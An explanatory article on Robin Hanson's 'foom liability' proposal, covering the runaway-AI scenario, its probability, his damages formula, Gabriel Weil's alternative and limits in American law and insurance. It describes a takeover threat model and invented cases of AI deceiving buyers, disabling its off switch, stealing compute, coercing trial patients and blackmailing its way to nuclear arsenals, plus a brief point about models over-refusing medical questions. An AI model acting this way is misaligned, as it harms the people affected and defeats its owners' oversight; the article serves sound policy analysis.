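# Robin Hanson's "foom liability" proposal for AI risk

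## The foom scenario, and why a sceptic proposed a policy for it

Foom liability is a proposed legal rule for artificial intelligence. The owner of an AI that hurt someone would pay damages even if the owner had been careful, and the damages would rise steeply with each feature the incident shared with runaway AI self-improvement. Robin Hanson proposed the rule in April 2023 in *Foom Liability*, a short post on the blog Overcoming Bias.

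Hanson is an economist at George Mason University and the author of *The Age of Em*, a book about a future economy of emulated human brains. According to his Google Play author page, he spent nine years in AI research at Lockheed and NASA and has worked on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, since 1988.

### What "foom" means

In a foom, one AI system improves itself so fast that it outpaces the rest of the world and escapes its owners' control. In Hanson's post, the scenario begins when somebody gives an AI the task of improving itself, and it finds a new way to do so. The innovation is secret, huge and unusually "lumpy", Hanson's word for progress that arrives in one large jump instead of many small steps. It helps with a very wide range of tasks and keeps producing rapid gains while the system's abilities grow by many orders of magnitude.

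This scenario depends heavily on secrecy. If rival projects could copy the trick, they would all speed up together and no single system would outrun the others. In *AI Risk Again*, a post of 3 March 2023, Hanson describes a venture that starts out tiny beside the world economy and becomes more powerful than the rest of the world put together, including all other AIs.

The system also changes from a tool into an agent that acts across many areas to reach its own goals. Its values, which Hanson defines as whatever best explains its choices, change radically as it grows. Its owners notice nothing worrying, or notice and do nothing, until the AI can hide its plans from them or seize control of itself and resist anyone who objects. It then keeps growing and, acting on its changed values, kills everyone.

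### Why Hanson doubts it

Hanson grants that foom is logically possible but argues that it would require a combination of rare events. He polled his 77,000 Twitter followers and found that foom was the main AI fear of most who answered. He then made his argument in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, an essay published in the magazine Quillette on 14 April 2023. In the key passage, which Panickssery (2023) copied to the Effective Altruism Forum in *"What Are Reasonable AI Fears?" by Robin Hanson*, Hanson gives foom "much less than one percent probability overall".

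Hanson doubts the scenario partly because it requires an innovation with several rare properties. Very lumpy advances are rare in the history of technology, as are techniques that improve abilities across the board and powerful techniques that one project keeps to itself for long. An innovation with all three properties must be rarer still. Hanson also argues that capable systems do not obviously turn into agents, and that their values do not typically change radically as they grow. Owners who heavily test and monitor a very profitable machine would be unlikely to miss such a change.

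In *AI Risk Again*, Hanson expects the world economy, which now doubles about every fifteen years, to start doubling every few months or faster some time in the next few centuries, after a transition of roughly a decade. He thinks AI is the most likely cause. But he expects many ventures to share in that growth. He allows that humans, farming and industry may each have arrived through a single underlying innovation, though even then large parts of the existing world began growing faster together. He also thinks a decade is plenty of time for ordinary testing to catch an AI whose behaviour has drifted from what its owners want.

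In the comments on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, one participant challenged the testing claim by suggesting just checking whether software has bugs in real life. Hanson also wrote in March 2023 that the new chatbots were especially unlike the self-improving, broadly able agents that people feared. A few weeks later, a commenter in the LessWrong thread on the essay, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears by Robin Hanson*, answered that AI agents already existed and that more were coming. AI agents have since become ordinary commercial products, so of the assumptions Hanson considered unlikely, agency is now the hardest to call unlikely.

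Hanson had debated the foom scenario in 2008 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their long series of blog posts later became a book, but neither persuaded the other. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to redesign itself would use each improvement to make the next, so that one small project could pull ahead of everybody else. Hanson thought that innovations would stay small relative to the world and would spread, as they nearly always had.

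### The arithmetic of stacked assumptions

In the passage that Panickssery copied, Hanson estimates the probability of the whole scenario but not of its individual assumptions. The total can be tiny even if no single assumption is especially unlikely. To take an invented example, if six independent assumptions each have a one in three chance of holding, the chance that all six hold is (1/3)⁶, or about 0.14 percent.

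The doubtful step is treating the assumptions as independent. Vasco Grilo, commenting under Panickssery's post, pointed out that lumpy progress and broad improvement look "quite correlated", since an AI able to improve itself would probably advance fast. When assumptions are correlated, the correct calculation multiplies the chance of the first by the chance of the second given the first, then by the chance of the third given both, and so on. The right-hand column below uses these conditional probabilities, again with invented numbers.

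| Assumption | Chance taken alone | Chance if everything above it holds |
|---|---|---|
| The innovation is lumpy | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| It works across many tasks | 1/3 | 4/5 |
| It stays secret | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| The AI becomes an agent | 1/3 | 4/5 |
| Its values change radically | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Its owners fail to notice or act | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| All six | about 0.14% | about 2.7% |

The total is now nearly twenty times larger, although no assumption has become certain. It grows again if one of the six assumptions is unnecessary. The commenter on LessWrong thought the change in values was unnecessary, because an AI might have had bad values before it began to grow. Removing that row and leaving the others unchanged raises the total from 2.7 percent to 5.3 percent.

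Yudkowsky calls the general mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. He argues in Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* that people who are reluctant to give any stage a very high probability can make anything seem almost impossible by listing enough stages. His example, reproduced in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* on Jeff Kaufman's blog, is the forecaster Nate Silver, who underestimated Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination in 2016. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver judged the later primaries by his initial beliefs about Trump, when he should have asked what he would believe if Trump had already won the early ones.

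None of this makes foom likely. Multiplying is correct if the conditional probabilities are right, and someone who shares Hanson's reading of history could fill in the right-hand column and still get a result far below one percent. But that result would depend mainly on the reading of history, and the length of the list would add little support.

### The spring of 2023

By the time the essay appeared, the public argument was about whether to stop AI research. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from new technology, had issued a petition for a six-month moratorium. Hanson put the number of signatures at ten thousand. Yudkowsky had gone further in Time magazine, calling for a complete and indefinite worldwide shutdown because he thought the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI under present conditions was that "literally everyone on Earth will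 die".

Hanson opposed both. In *AI Risk Again* he disputes that a pause merely spreads the same progress over more years. He writes that fear of nuclear accidents led to regulation that has kept nuclear power from most of its potential for seventy years, and he worries that the same could happen to AI. He also thinks it is too early to learn much about controlling systems whose details nobody knows yet, just as nobody in 1500 could have worked out how to control twentieth-century weapons.

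Hanson makes one concession in the Quillette essay, while discussing ordinary commercial AI rather than foom. He expects the worst failures there to look like military coups, or like managers stealing from a firm's owners, and he expects the firm and its customers to suffer most of the harm. But where a failure might hurt outsiders more than the organisation that caused it, he writes that "we should plausibly extend liability law to cover such cases", and perhaps require insurance. Within days he applied the idea to foom in the liability post, which was online by the evening of 20 April, US time, when Yudkowsky replied to it on Twitter. The blogger Peter McCluskey, in a June 2023 post also called *Foom Liability*, describes Hanson's proposal as partly a response to the calls for a pause.

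### A rule for people who disagree about the risk

Hanson puts the probability of foom far below one percent. He explains in *Foom Liability* that he proposed a policy for it anyway because he does not want policy to depend on anyone's estimate of the risk, including his own. He prefers what he calls robust policies, which should do more good than harm across a wide range of assumptions. A robust policy for foom would bring large benefits if the risk is high and impose little burden if it is low. People who disagree about the risk could accept such a policy without settling their disagreement.

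A moratorium sacrifices the same progress whether or not foom was ever going to happen, so anyone who thinks foom very unlikely will see mostly the loss. Hanson wants a rule whose burden varies with the danger. The full scenario is so specific, he reasons, that for every case of it there should be many "near misses", in which an AI tries to hide its plans or take control from its owners and fails, or succeeds but lacks the breadth of ability to do existential damage. If owners must pay when a near miss hurts someone, and pay more the closer it came to the full scenario, their efforts to avoid near misses should also make the catastrophe less likely. If foom isn't a real danger, near misses and lawsuits will be rare, and the industry will carry on much as before.

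Hanson had not always emphasized robustness. In *AI as Software Broad Analysis*, a grant proposal to the same Future of Life Institute eight years earlier, Hanson (2015) agreed that everyone prefers robust solutions but warned that "robustness can be expensive". The liability rule is meant to be robust without being expensive.

Hanson's preference for law as the instrument predates this proposal. In *Prefer Law to Values*, dated 10 October 2009 in Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, he argued that people should worry less about giving robots the right values and more about sharing with them a law that both sides accept. On this view, a good law lets humans live beside capable machines with quite different values. He returned to the theme in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, arguing that if robots grow powerful gradually, and at each step respect the law that keeps the peace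 among humans, they will have no more reason to exterminate humanity than working people now have to exterminate retirees.

The obvious doubt is that a powerful enough AI would no longer need to fear the law. *Might Law Save Us from Uncaring AI*, a sympathetic reply, opens by saying that law might protect humans while AIs are about as weak as they are, but that it is harder to see why it would once AIs are far stronger. Foom is the extreme case, because it removes the gradual growth on which Hanson's older argument relied. No court could enforce a ruling against an AI stronger than the rest of the world combined. The 2023 proposal avoids this problem by threatening the AI's human owners, who can be sued and have money to lose, and does so while the AI is still weak enough to fail.

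### The legal terms

The proposal falls under tort law, which lets one person sue another for harm other than a breach of contract. Gabriel Weil, a law professor whose own plan for AI liability resembles Hanson's, gives the standard example of suing the other driver after a car accident (Filan 2024, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*).

Liability for car accidents usually depends on negligence. A driver who hits a pedestrian while texting owes damages, but one who took reasonable care may owe nothing for the same injury. Under strict liability, taking precautions is no defence. Weil gives two examples in *Your AI Breaks It?*, an article for Noema magazine. Someone who sets off dynamite must pay if the rubble strikes a passer-by, and someone who keeps a pet tiger must pay if it bites off a neighbour's hand.

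Hanson uses the same two examples but draws the line a little differently. He separates familiar activities from unfamiliar ones, where it is harder to judge how much care is enough. Since nobody knows the proper level of care against foom, he groups AI with the tigers. Weil describes a narrower category of "abnormally dangerous" activities, which must be uncommon and also able to create large risks for others even when done carefully, so an activity does not qualify just because it is new.

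Compensatory damages match the victim's harm, and in theory leave the victim as well off as if the injury had never happened. Hanson would add punitive damages on top because some harms never lead to a penalty. Suppose a careless blaster does $100,000 of damage in each accident and victims sue successfully one time in four. The blaster then pays an average of $25,000 per accident, and has too little reason to stop. Damages of four times the harm would bring the average back to $100,000. American courts do not award punitive damages on that reasoning alone. Weil tells Filan that they first require malice or recklessness. Hanson's own multiplier would depend on how closely the incident resembled foom.

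All of these incentives weaken when the defendant is what lawyers call judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay. A company worth $1 billion loses $1 billion if it faces a $50 billion award, so the threat of a $500 billion award would deter it no more. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) notes, in a discussion of nuclear power and AI, that a defendant's solvency already limits its liability in practice. For the largest AI developers, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers this problem at about $20 billion, an amount that insurers could feasibly cover in whole or in large part. Hanson's remedy is compulsory insurance, which would require anyone at substantial risk of liability to prove beforehand that they could pay.

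## What triggers the extra damages, and how they are calculated

The proposal depends on near misses, but Hanson's post describes them only loosely. When a commenter asked exactly what kind of near miss would trigger liability, Hanson replied with a four-part test: A hurt B, A had a duty not to, an AI mediated the harm, and at least one of eight listed conditions was present.

This test covers far more than failed takeovers, and the AI need not have improved itself. In a forum discussion of the proposal, one participant imagined an owner who lets an AI send emails without limits or supervision. If the AI ran a phishing scam, the victims could point to negligent monitoring, one of the eight conditions, even though the AI never tried to escape anyone's control. The participant thought this made sense because the same carelessness could help an AI start a pandemic.

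The owner still owes damages only if someone is harmed, so the owner owes nothing if engineers catch an AI copying itself to an outside server before it harms anyone. The duty requirement also excludes some losses, such as a firm losing its customers to a rival's better AI, because businesses ordinarily have no duty to spare each other from competition.

### The eight conditions

Hanson lists the conditions in a single sentence without examples, so the examples in this table are invented.

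| Condition | Example | Matching step in the foom scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improving | A trading program rewrites its own risk limits and loses its clients' savings | Someone gives an AI the task of improving itself |
| Agentic | An assistant told to cut costs cancels a clinic's oxygen deliveries on its own initiative | The system becomes an agent |
| Wide scope of tasks | An office AI that handles both email and payroll acts on a fake email and empties the payroll account | The innovation helps with many kinds of task |
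| Intentional deception | A sales agent that has read a recall notice tells a buyer the heater is safe | The AI hides its plans |
| Negligent owner monitoring | A warehouse ignores weeks of alerts about a robot that later injures a worker | The owners fail to notice or to act |
| Values changing greatly | A companion chatbot drifts, over months of further training, from comforting users to isolating them | The AI's values change radically |
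| Fighting its owners for self-control | A plant's control system disables its off switch during a chemical leak | The AI seizes control of itself |
| Stealing non-owner property | An AI breaks into a hospital's servers to use their computing power | None |

The list leaves out the three parts of the scenario that separate a capability explosion from ordinary misbehaviour: the innovation's secrecy, its huge size, and the rapid gains that continue over many orders of magnitude. A program would add one condition to the count whether it made itself a thousand times more capable in a week or adjusted a few of its own settings. Hanson does not explain the omissions. One practical advantage of his list is that a court could probably establish whether an AI lied or stole more easily than whether its designers had found a historic breakthrough.

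The comment and the post also differ slightly. In the comment, a condition only has to be present, while in the post the damages depend on how many conditions "contributed to causing harm". The two are consistent if the presence of a condition triggers the extra damages and the number that contributed determines the amount. But it will often be hard to judge whether a condition contributed. If an AI that can do a thousand tasks injures someone while doing one of them, it is unclear whether its breadth helped cause the injury.

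Lawyers could also stretch the conditions to fit routine accidents. A commenter on the post imagined a self-driving car that runs someone over. If the owner had wanted to go the other way, the victim's lawyer might argue that the car was fighting its owner for control.

### The damages formula

The owner would owe damages of D = (M + H) × F^N, where H is the harm the victims suffered and N is the number of conditions that contributed to it. Policymakers would choose M and F. Hanson gives no values for them, requiring only that M be greater than zero and F greater than one.

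Suppose an AI does $10 million of harm and M is $1 million. If F is 2 and three conditions contributed, the owner owes $11 million × 2³, or $88 million. If all eight contributed, the owner owes $11 million × 2⁸, or $2.816 billion. The amount owed depends heavily on F.

| Conditions that contributed | F = 1.1 | F = 2 | F = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $12.1 million | $22 million | $110 million |
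| Three | $14.6 million | $88 million | $11 billion |
| Eight | $23.6 million | $2.816 billion | $1,100 trillion |

The bottom right figure is several times the yearly output of the world economy, and the bottom left is little more than twice the harm. Hanson suggests that people who agree on the general idea could then "just argue over the particular values". But people who fear foom have good reason to want a large F, and those who dismiss it have good reason to want an F close to one, so choosing F would probably revive the disagreement about risk that Hanson hoped to avoid.

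F also determines how much an owner saves by preventing one condition. Each condition prevented divides the damages by F, which cuts them by half when F is 2 and by 90 percent when F is 10. The percentage saved is the same however many conditions there are, but the dollar amount grows with the number of conditions. In the example, with F at 2, going from three conditions to two saves $44 million, and going from eight to seven saves $1.408 billion.

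M matters when the harm is small. Suppose an AI deceives its owners, fights them for control and steals, but does only $1,000 of damage before they stop it. With F at 2 and no M, the owner would owe $8,000, too little for a large company to notice. With M at $1 million, the owner would owe about $8 million. M therefore sets a minimum penalty for dangerous behaviour that happened to do little harm. It makes hardly any difference once the harm reaches hundreds of millions of dollars.

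Although the formula gives D = M when both H and N are zero, nobody can claim damages under Hanson's trigger until an AI has hurt someone. This answers one commenter's objection that M has to be zero because otherwise everybody would owe damages at all times, before doing anything.

The same commenter had a better objection, about linked events. Suppose market chaos in Los Angeles lets an AI buy up property there, and contaminated water in Seattle drives residents to other cities. The victims will want a single case that counts all the conditions together, while the owner will want two. In the earlier example, one case with four conditions and $10 million of harm would cost the owner $176 million at F = 2. Two cases, each with two conditions and $5 million of harm, would cost $48 million in total. The commenter feared that sophisticated AIs would learn to spread their violations across several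 nominally separate agents, which would be harder to shut off than one.

M creates the opposite problem when there are many victims. If an incident with three conditions costs a thousand people $1,000 each, a single joint case yields $16 million, but a thousand separate cases yield about $8 billion, because M is added in each one. Hanson's post does not define a case, so a statute would have to.

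### Who receives the money

Paying victims $88 million for $10 million of harm would leave them far richer than before the accident. In June 2024 Hanson added a sentence to the post: "We'd want not much more than D to be paid to those harm", with the rest going to "a much more diffuse recipient". But D is the whole award, so paying it to the victims would leave nothing for anyone else. Judging from the formula, Hanson probably meant H, the harm, so that victims would receive roughly what they lost and a wider group would receive the rest.

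Hanson gives no reason for the change. One likely reason is that people who could collect eight times their losses would have little incentive to avoid being hurt and some incentive to exaggerate their losses. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, had already discussed diverting part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund. The owner pays the same amount whoever receives it, so the deterrent remains.

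### Two other ways to set the amount

Economists already had a rule for punitive damages when Hanson wrote. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that courts should ordinarily award them if, and only if, the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. Total damages should then equal the harm divided by the probability of being held liable, as in the earlier example of the careless blaster.

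Hanson's multiplier does not measure the chance of escaping liability. If F is 2, meeting three conditions multiplies damages by eight, which would be correct under Polinsky and Shavell's rule if victims won compensation one time in eight. The connection is plausible for deception, since people will less often trace a harm to an AI that hides what it did, but it is much weaker for a wide scope of tasks. The rule gives no usable multiplier for extinction, where the probability of being held liable is zero and the multiplier would be infinite.

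Weil's paper, which cites Hanson's post, starts from the catastrophe. Since nobody can collect damages after extinction, Weil would charge the developer beforehand for having risked it, and would add the charge to lawsuits over smaller, related harms. He explains the calculation in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. Each plaintiff's punitive damages, S, are

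S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N here is an amount of money, unlike Hanson's N. It is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the developer trained or deployed the system. C_P is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, and C_T is the total harm from the system that courts can compensate, so the first fraction is the plaintiff's share of that harm.

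The second fraction adjusts for how closely the plaintiff's injury is related to the catastrophe. E_P is an elasticity, which measures how much the uninsurable risk falls when the developer takes precautions against injuries like the plaintiff's. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, E_P is 1. If they reduce the uninsurable risk by only 10 percent, E_P is 0.2. E_A is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

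Weil's example is an AI that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. Suppose deploying it carried a one in a million chance of human extinction. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so the deaths of eight billion people would count as $80 quadrillion, and one millionth of that is $80 billion. If one group of patients suffered $10 million of the $100 million in total injuries, and their injuries had average elasticity, their punitive damages would be a tenth of the $80 billion, or $8 billion. If the elasticity were half the average, they would receive $4 billion.

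Under Hanson's formula, the developer would owe $88 million for the same patients' injuries if M were $1 million, F were 2 and three conditions were met. F would have to be about 9 for the developer to owe $8 billion. Choosing a value for F therefore implies a view of how much danger a near miss reveals, even though the formula contains no probability of catastrophe.

The two formulas also reward different precautions. If a developer prevents some of the small harms without making catastrophe less likely, it pays less in both compensation and multiplied damages under Hanson's formula. Under Weil's, it pays less compensation but the same total in punitive damages, unless no compensable harm remains. Weil includes the elasticities because he worries that companies might eliminate the embarrassing small failures and leave the large risk in place.

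### Fixed formula or expert estimate

Weil criticised Hanson's formula in a 2024 interview with Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. He finds it fairly arbitrary to use the number of conditions met as an exponent, and he isn't convinced that the conditions deserve equal weight. He also points out that many of them are matters of degree, so a court would not know what to do with an AI that was "sorta kinda self-improving".

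Hanson could address some of this by giving each condition its own factor and counting a half-met condition as half. But Weil says Hanson told him the formula was meant to limit the discretion of judges and juries, and each refinement would restore some of that discretion. Weil thinks a good deal of it would remain anyway. With F at 10, a jury's decision on whether the AI "intended" to deceive would determine 90 percent of the award.

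Still, Weil's formula is much harder for a jury to apply. It requires an estimate of the probability that a particular system would have caused a catastrophe, and experts disagree enormously about that. Weil suggests testing the model to estimate whether it could carry out various catastrophic plans and how likely it would be to try. He accepts that the estimates will be rough, but thinks they only need to be free of systematic bias, because developers respond to the damages they expect on average.

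Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, is less confident. He expects courts' estimates to be ad hoc and to vary widely, and doubts that small harms related to the catastrophe will be easy to find. He also thinks punitive damages would be so unpredictable that companies might prefer to invest in good lawyers over safety. Trout directs these objections at Weil, but they partly favour Hanson's proposal, because developers can see in advance from a published list which behaviours will be expensive. Cooter, in *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis*, likewise holds that juries need precise instructions to make consistent punitive awards. Fixed multipliers also have a precedent in American antitrust law, where winning plaintiffs receive three times their losses.

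As a compromise, Filan proposed taking a year to design a simple formula that approximates Weil's, trading some accuracy for predictability. Weil agreed that this would be valuable if juries could easily estimate the inputs, but he did not think the technical knowledge existed yet. Weil's list of warning signs for estimating catastrophic risk includes deception, breadth of capabilities, capacity for self-modification and resistance to shutdown, which are all close to conditions on Hanson's list. Hanson's conditions might therefore serve as a first draft of the simple formula, with weights based on evidence.

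### Limits in American law

American courts could not simply adopt either scheme, because they require malice or recklessness for extra damages. Weil describes recklessness as conduct far worse than ordinary carelessness, while Hanson wants to charge even owners who took every reasonable precaution. Calandrillo (2012) argues that the requirement of egregious behaviour has no economic justification. But courts have not followed Polinsky and Shavell on this in more than twenty-five years, and Weil does not expect them to follow him. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he adds that courts cannot drop the requirement for AI alone.

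The Constitution also limits the amount. The leading case is *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003). An insurer had refused to settle claims over a car accident, exposing its customer to a judgment far above his policy limit. Utah's highest court approved $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation, relying partly on testimony that the company would be punished for such conduct in at most one of every 50,000 cases. Polinsky and Shavell's multiplier would have justified an even larger award. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, holding that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages satisfy due process. When the compensation is substantial, the limit may be close to one to one.

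Most of Hanson's multipliers would exceed those limits. In the example with $10 million of harm and F at 2, three conditions produce $78 million beyond compensation, a ratio of 7.8 to 1. A fourth condition raises the ratio to 16.6 to 1. With F at 10, a single condition produces a ratio of 10 to 1. If a court limited the ratio to 1 to 1 because $10 million is substantial compensation, even one condition with F at 2 would slightly exceed the limit.

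The closest precedent for charging a defendant for harm that never happened is the U.S. Supreme Court's *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993). TXO had tried to cheat another company out of oil and gas royalties. The Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on only $19,000 of actual damages, more than 500 times as much, partly because the other company could have lost millions. But TXO had acted in bad faith, and the company it tried to cheat was a party to the case. In a near miss, nearly all the potential victims are outside the lawsuit. *State Farm* bars courts from using punitive damages to decide other people's hypothetical claims, and in 2007 the Court held that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people who are not parties to the case.

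A statute would remove some of these obstacles. A state legislature could drop the malice requirement for AI cases and make juries follow the formula. Due process also requires fair notice of how severe a penalty may be, and a formula set by statute would give much better notice than a jury's estimate of extinction risk. Weil thinks a statute might satisfy much of the Court's concern about notice, but the limits on the ratio might still apply. Some states would also have to make an exception to their caps on punitive damages. North Carolina, for instance, limits them to three times compensation or $250,000, whichever is greater.

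Weil told AXRP that statutes changing tort law almost always make it harder to sue. He is more hopeful about passing a law that expands liability if lawmakers are seriously considering a moratorium, because making companies pay for the harm they cause would then look like the milder choice.

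## Strict liability and compulsory insurance in place of regulation

Hanson's *Foom Liability* proposes strict liability because nobody can yet say what proper care against foom would be, so a court would have no standard for judging a developer's conduct.

Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that strict liability would also encourage safety research. Negligence only pushes developers to adopt established safety practices, and a developer that has adopted them isn't liable for the harm that remains. As an invented example, suppose the standard tests leave $10 million of expected harm, and a new monitoring method would cut it to $4 million at a cost of $2 million. A developer that ran the standard tests would have no financial reason to try the new method under negligence, but under strict liability it would spend $2 million to save $6 million in expected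 damages. Weil thinks this incentive matters a great deal because nobody knows how to make very capable AI systems reliable.

A commenter on Hanson's post objected that he had misdescribed the law. The commenter wrote that courts apply strict liability to activities they consider inherently dangerous, and that extending it to everything unfamiliar would tax innovation. Under such a rule, the builder of the first prestressed concrete building would have owed damages for any accident, however good the engineering. The commenter also feared that the rule would stay in force after the reason for it was gone, because people rarely like to make penalties for big corporations less certain.

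Hanson and the commenter are each partly right about the law. The Restatements, which are influential summaries of American court-made law, do consider how familiar an activity is. According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the 1977 version lists "common usage" as one of six factors, and its 2010 successor rules out strict liability for any activity in common use. But an activity must also be unusually dangerous to qualify. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) says frontier AI could conceivably do so. Courts seldom add to the list of qualifying activities, though, and they usually don't apply this rule to makers of dangerous objects who have already sold them, so Hanson's proposal would need a statute.

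Hanson responds to the objection that his rule would tax innovation by arguing that if near misses are rare, there would be few lawsuits. This argument was more convincing in 2023. Two of his eight conditions, agency and a wide scope of tasks, now describe ordinary commercial products, so a routine accident with an AI assistant could trigger the rule.

Ramakrishnan gives a fuller economic case against strict liability. He argues that a developer that pays for all the harm its model does, but collects only part of the benefit, will hold back uses that are good for society overall. In his example, a developer that must pay whenever someone uses its model's answers about safe doses of a common medicine to harm themselves will make the model refuse such questions far too often. Weil would correct such problems with subsidies for beneficial AI. Ramakrishnan replies that even a heavily subsidised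 developer would still profit from suppressing the answers that lead to lawsuits.

This argument is strongest against a rule that covers every harm. Ramakrishnan accepts that an egregious malfunction, such as a model urging a user to commit suicide, is powerful evidence of negligence, and he would let a jury find for the victim without further proof. Deceiving people, stealing and fighting the owner for control look much like malfunctions of this kind. A version of Hanson's rule limited to those three conditions would suppress few useful products.

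### Where fault comes back in

One of the eight conditions is "negligent owner monitoring". To apply it, a court must decide how closely a careful owner would have watched the AI, a sort of judgment that strict liability was supposed to make unnecessary. A finding of negligence multiplies the damages by F if other conditions also contributed, and if none did, it also determines whether the rule applies at all.

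Hanson clarifies in the comments that the defendant must have had a duty to avoid the hurt, which creates another difficulty. The general duty in negligence law is to take reasonable care, so a court that used that duty would be applying negligence rather than strict liability. Hanson more likely meant that the harm must be of a kind the law already protects people against, but this would still leave a gap. Ramakrishnan points out that negligence law recognises a duty to avoid purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. If a developer's carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a customer, the customer may have no negligence claim. A victim who lost only money might therefore fail Hanson's duty test, even though intentional deception is on his list. A statute could close the gap by naming the harms it covers.

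### How the insurance requirement would work

Weil has sketched how a developer would prove in advance that it could pay damages, a step Hanson doesn't describe. A regulator estimates the worst harm a system could do and sets the required amount of cover accordingly. The developer then shows that it has the money itself or finds an insurer to provide the cover. The insurer estimates the chance of a payout and sets a premium. A developer that can neither afford the premium nor raise the capital cannot deploy the system.

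If an insurer estimates the chance of a $10 billion payout at one in 500 a year, it expects to lose $20 million a year and will charge more than that to cover its costs and uncertainty. A developer that persuades the insurer that the chance is only one in 1,000 could save $10 million or more each year, before any accident or lawsuit has occurred.

The premium matters most for developers that underestimate the danger. Trout argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that the most successful developers are likely to be the ones that underestimate it most, and that insurance turns their uncertain future costs into certain present ones. On the AXRP podcast, Weil gave the example of Meta, where the prominent researcher Yann LeCun did not believe in extinction risk. Such a company might not worry much about liability alone, but it would still have to convince an insurer.

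Insurance can also make developers less careful, because the insurer pays for accidents. Insurers counter this with deductibles, inspections and conditions on coverage, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that insurance reduces harm only where these measures more than offset the lost caution. One commenter on Hanson's post suggested always making companies pay 20 percent of the damages themselves, and halving the penalty for those that had an independent safety audit.

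Hanson's wording would let a rich company prove that it can pay damages from its own assets instead of buying insurance. This solves the problem of companies going bankrupt before they pay, but it leaves no outside insurer with a reason to be cautious. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout would close a similar loophole by barring "pure captives", insurers that cover only the company that owns them.

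### Insurers or regulators

In *Foom Liability*, McCluskey argues that whoever has to pay for an accident will study the risks more carefully than politicians, bureaucrats or standards committees made up of company representatives. He also thinks established firms are less likely to use liability than regulation to protect themselves from competitors, and that liability is less likely to permanently stifle good technology.

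Weil argues for liability on the grounds that it requires the government to know less in advance. To write a good safety rule, a regulator must know how large a danger is and what would reduce it before anything has gone wrong. A jury decides after a particular system has failed, and can use how it failed as evidence of how dangerous it was. Until then, liability leaves the choice of precautions to the developers, who employ most of the experts.

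Weil told AXRP that a worldwide ban would be extraordinarily difficult to enforce. He thinks a tax works well for carbon dioxide because every ton does the same damage, but would suit AI less well because two systems of the same size can differ greatly in danger. He also distrusts yes-or-no licensing decisions, and would prefer the regulator to set the amount of insurance and leave the market to determine whether a system is worth its risks.

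Van der Merwe and colleagues agree that courts can adapt to new technology and are harder for an industry to capture than a single agency, but they would choose regulation over liability if they could have only one. If a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that an AI was involved. Election interference rarely causes an injury that anyone can sue over. Lawsuits can take years or decades, and most settle before a court makes new law. Van der Merwe and colleagues want liability to fill the gap until regulation arrives and to support it afterwards.

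Weil would address the problem of delay through legislation, which could announce the rules before the first case. He concedes that tort law cannot handle election interference, and that developers may be unable to stop hackers working for a foreign state. He also admits that compulsory insurance is "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and regulation, which is true of Hanson's version as well. Hanson's rule could replace detailed safety standards, but it would still need a regulator to decide which projects need cover and how much, check that the insurers are sound, and stop uninsured projects.

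### McCluskey's forecast

McCluskey first thought Hanson's proposal amounted to a near-total ban on artificial general intelligence. By June 2023 he saw it as a modest improvement over any likely pause or ban. He wants the most ambitious AI labs worldwide to carry insurance against roughly $10 billion to $100 billion in damages.

McCluskey guesses that liability would provide only a tenth of the ideal incentive, because no company could pay for the worst accidents. But he worries more about overconfident labs than about labs that knowingly risk extinction. In his example, a lab trains a system that its insurer thinks has a 5 percent chance of starting a minor war, and that he thinks has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. The lab could respond to the cost of insuring against the war without believing in the risk of extinction.

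McCluskey would also penalise some incidents that hurt nobody. He imagines an AI that hacks and blackmails its way into apparent control of several nuclear arsenals, then gets shut down without clear harm to innocent people. He suggests a penalty of $10 billion, give or take a factor of ten. Hanson's rule would impose no penalty because it requires a victim, so McCluskey's would work more like a regulator's fine than a tort award.

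He then lists five outcomes, with probabilities that he calls vague intuitions. All five assume some international agreement on strict liability for foom-like accidents.

| Outcome | What happens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | Insurers are reluctant to cover key research, and expected court awards keep rising | 5% |
| Leaky ban | Labs postpone risky training, while startups build powerful systems that escape the legal definition | 55% |
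| Well-judged delay | Insurers first ask more than $10 billion for a policy, then sell several at $3 billion; development slows by a year or two and safety research grows | 10% |
| Oligopoly | A handful of companies buy insurance and carry on much as before, while small ones drop out | 10% |
| No effect | Companies insure themselves or pursue powerful AI whatever the premium | 20% |

Hanson's precedent for the permanent ban is small aircraft, where he blames liability rules for holding back innovation. He quotes a complaint that most of the planes people fly are 40 years old or homemade. For the leaky ban, he points to Uber and Airbnb, which competed with taxis and hotels without meeting the legal definition of either. A leaky ban might give safety researchers "a year or five", but reckless companies would do more of the development.

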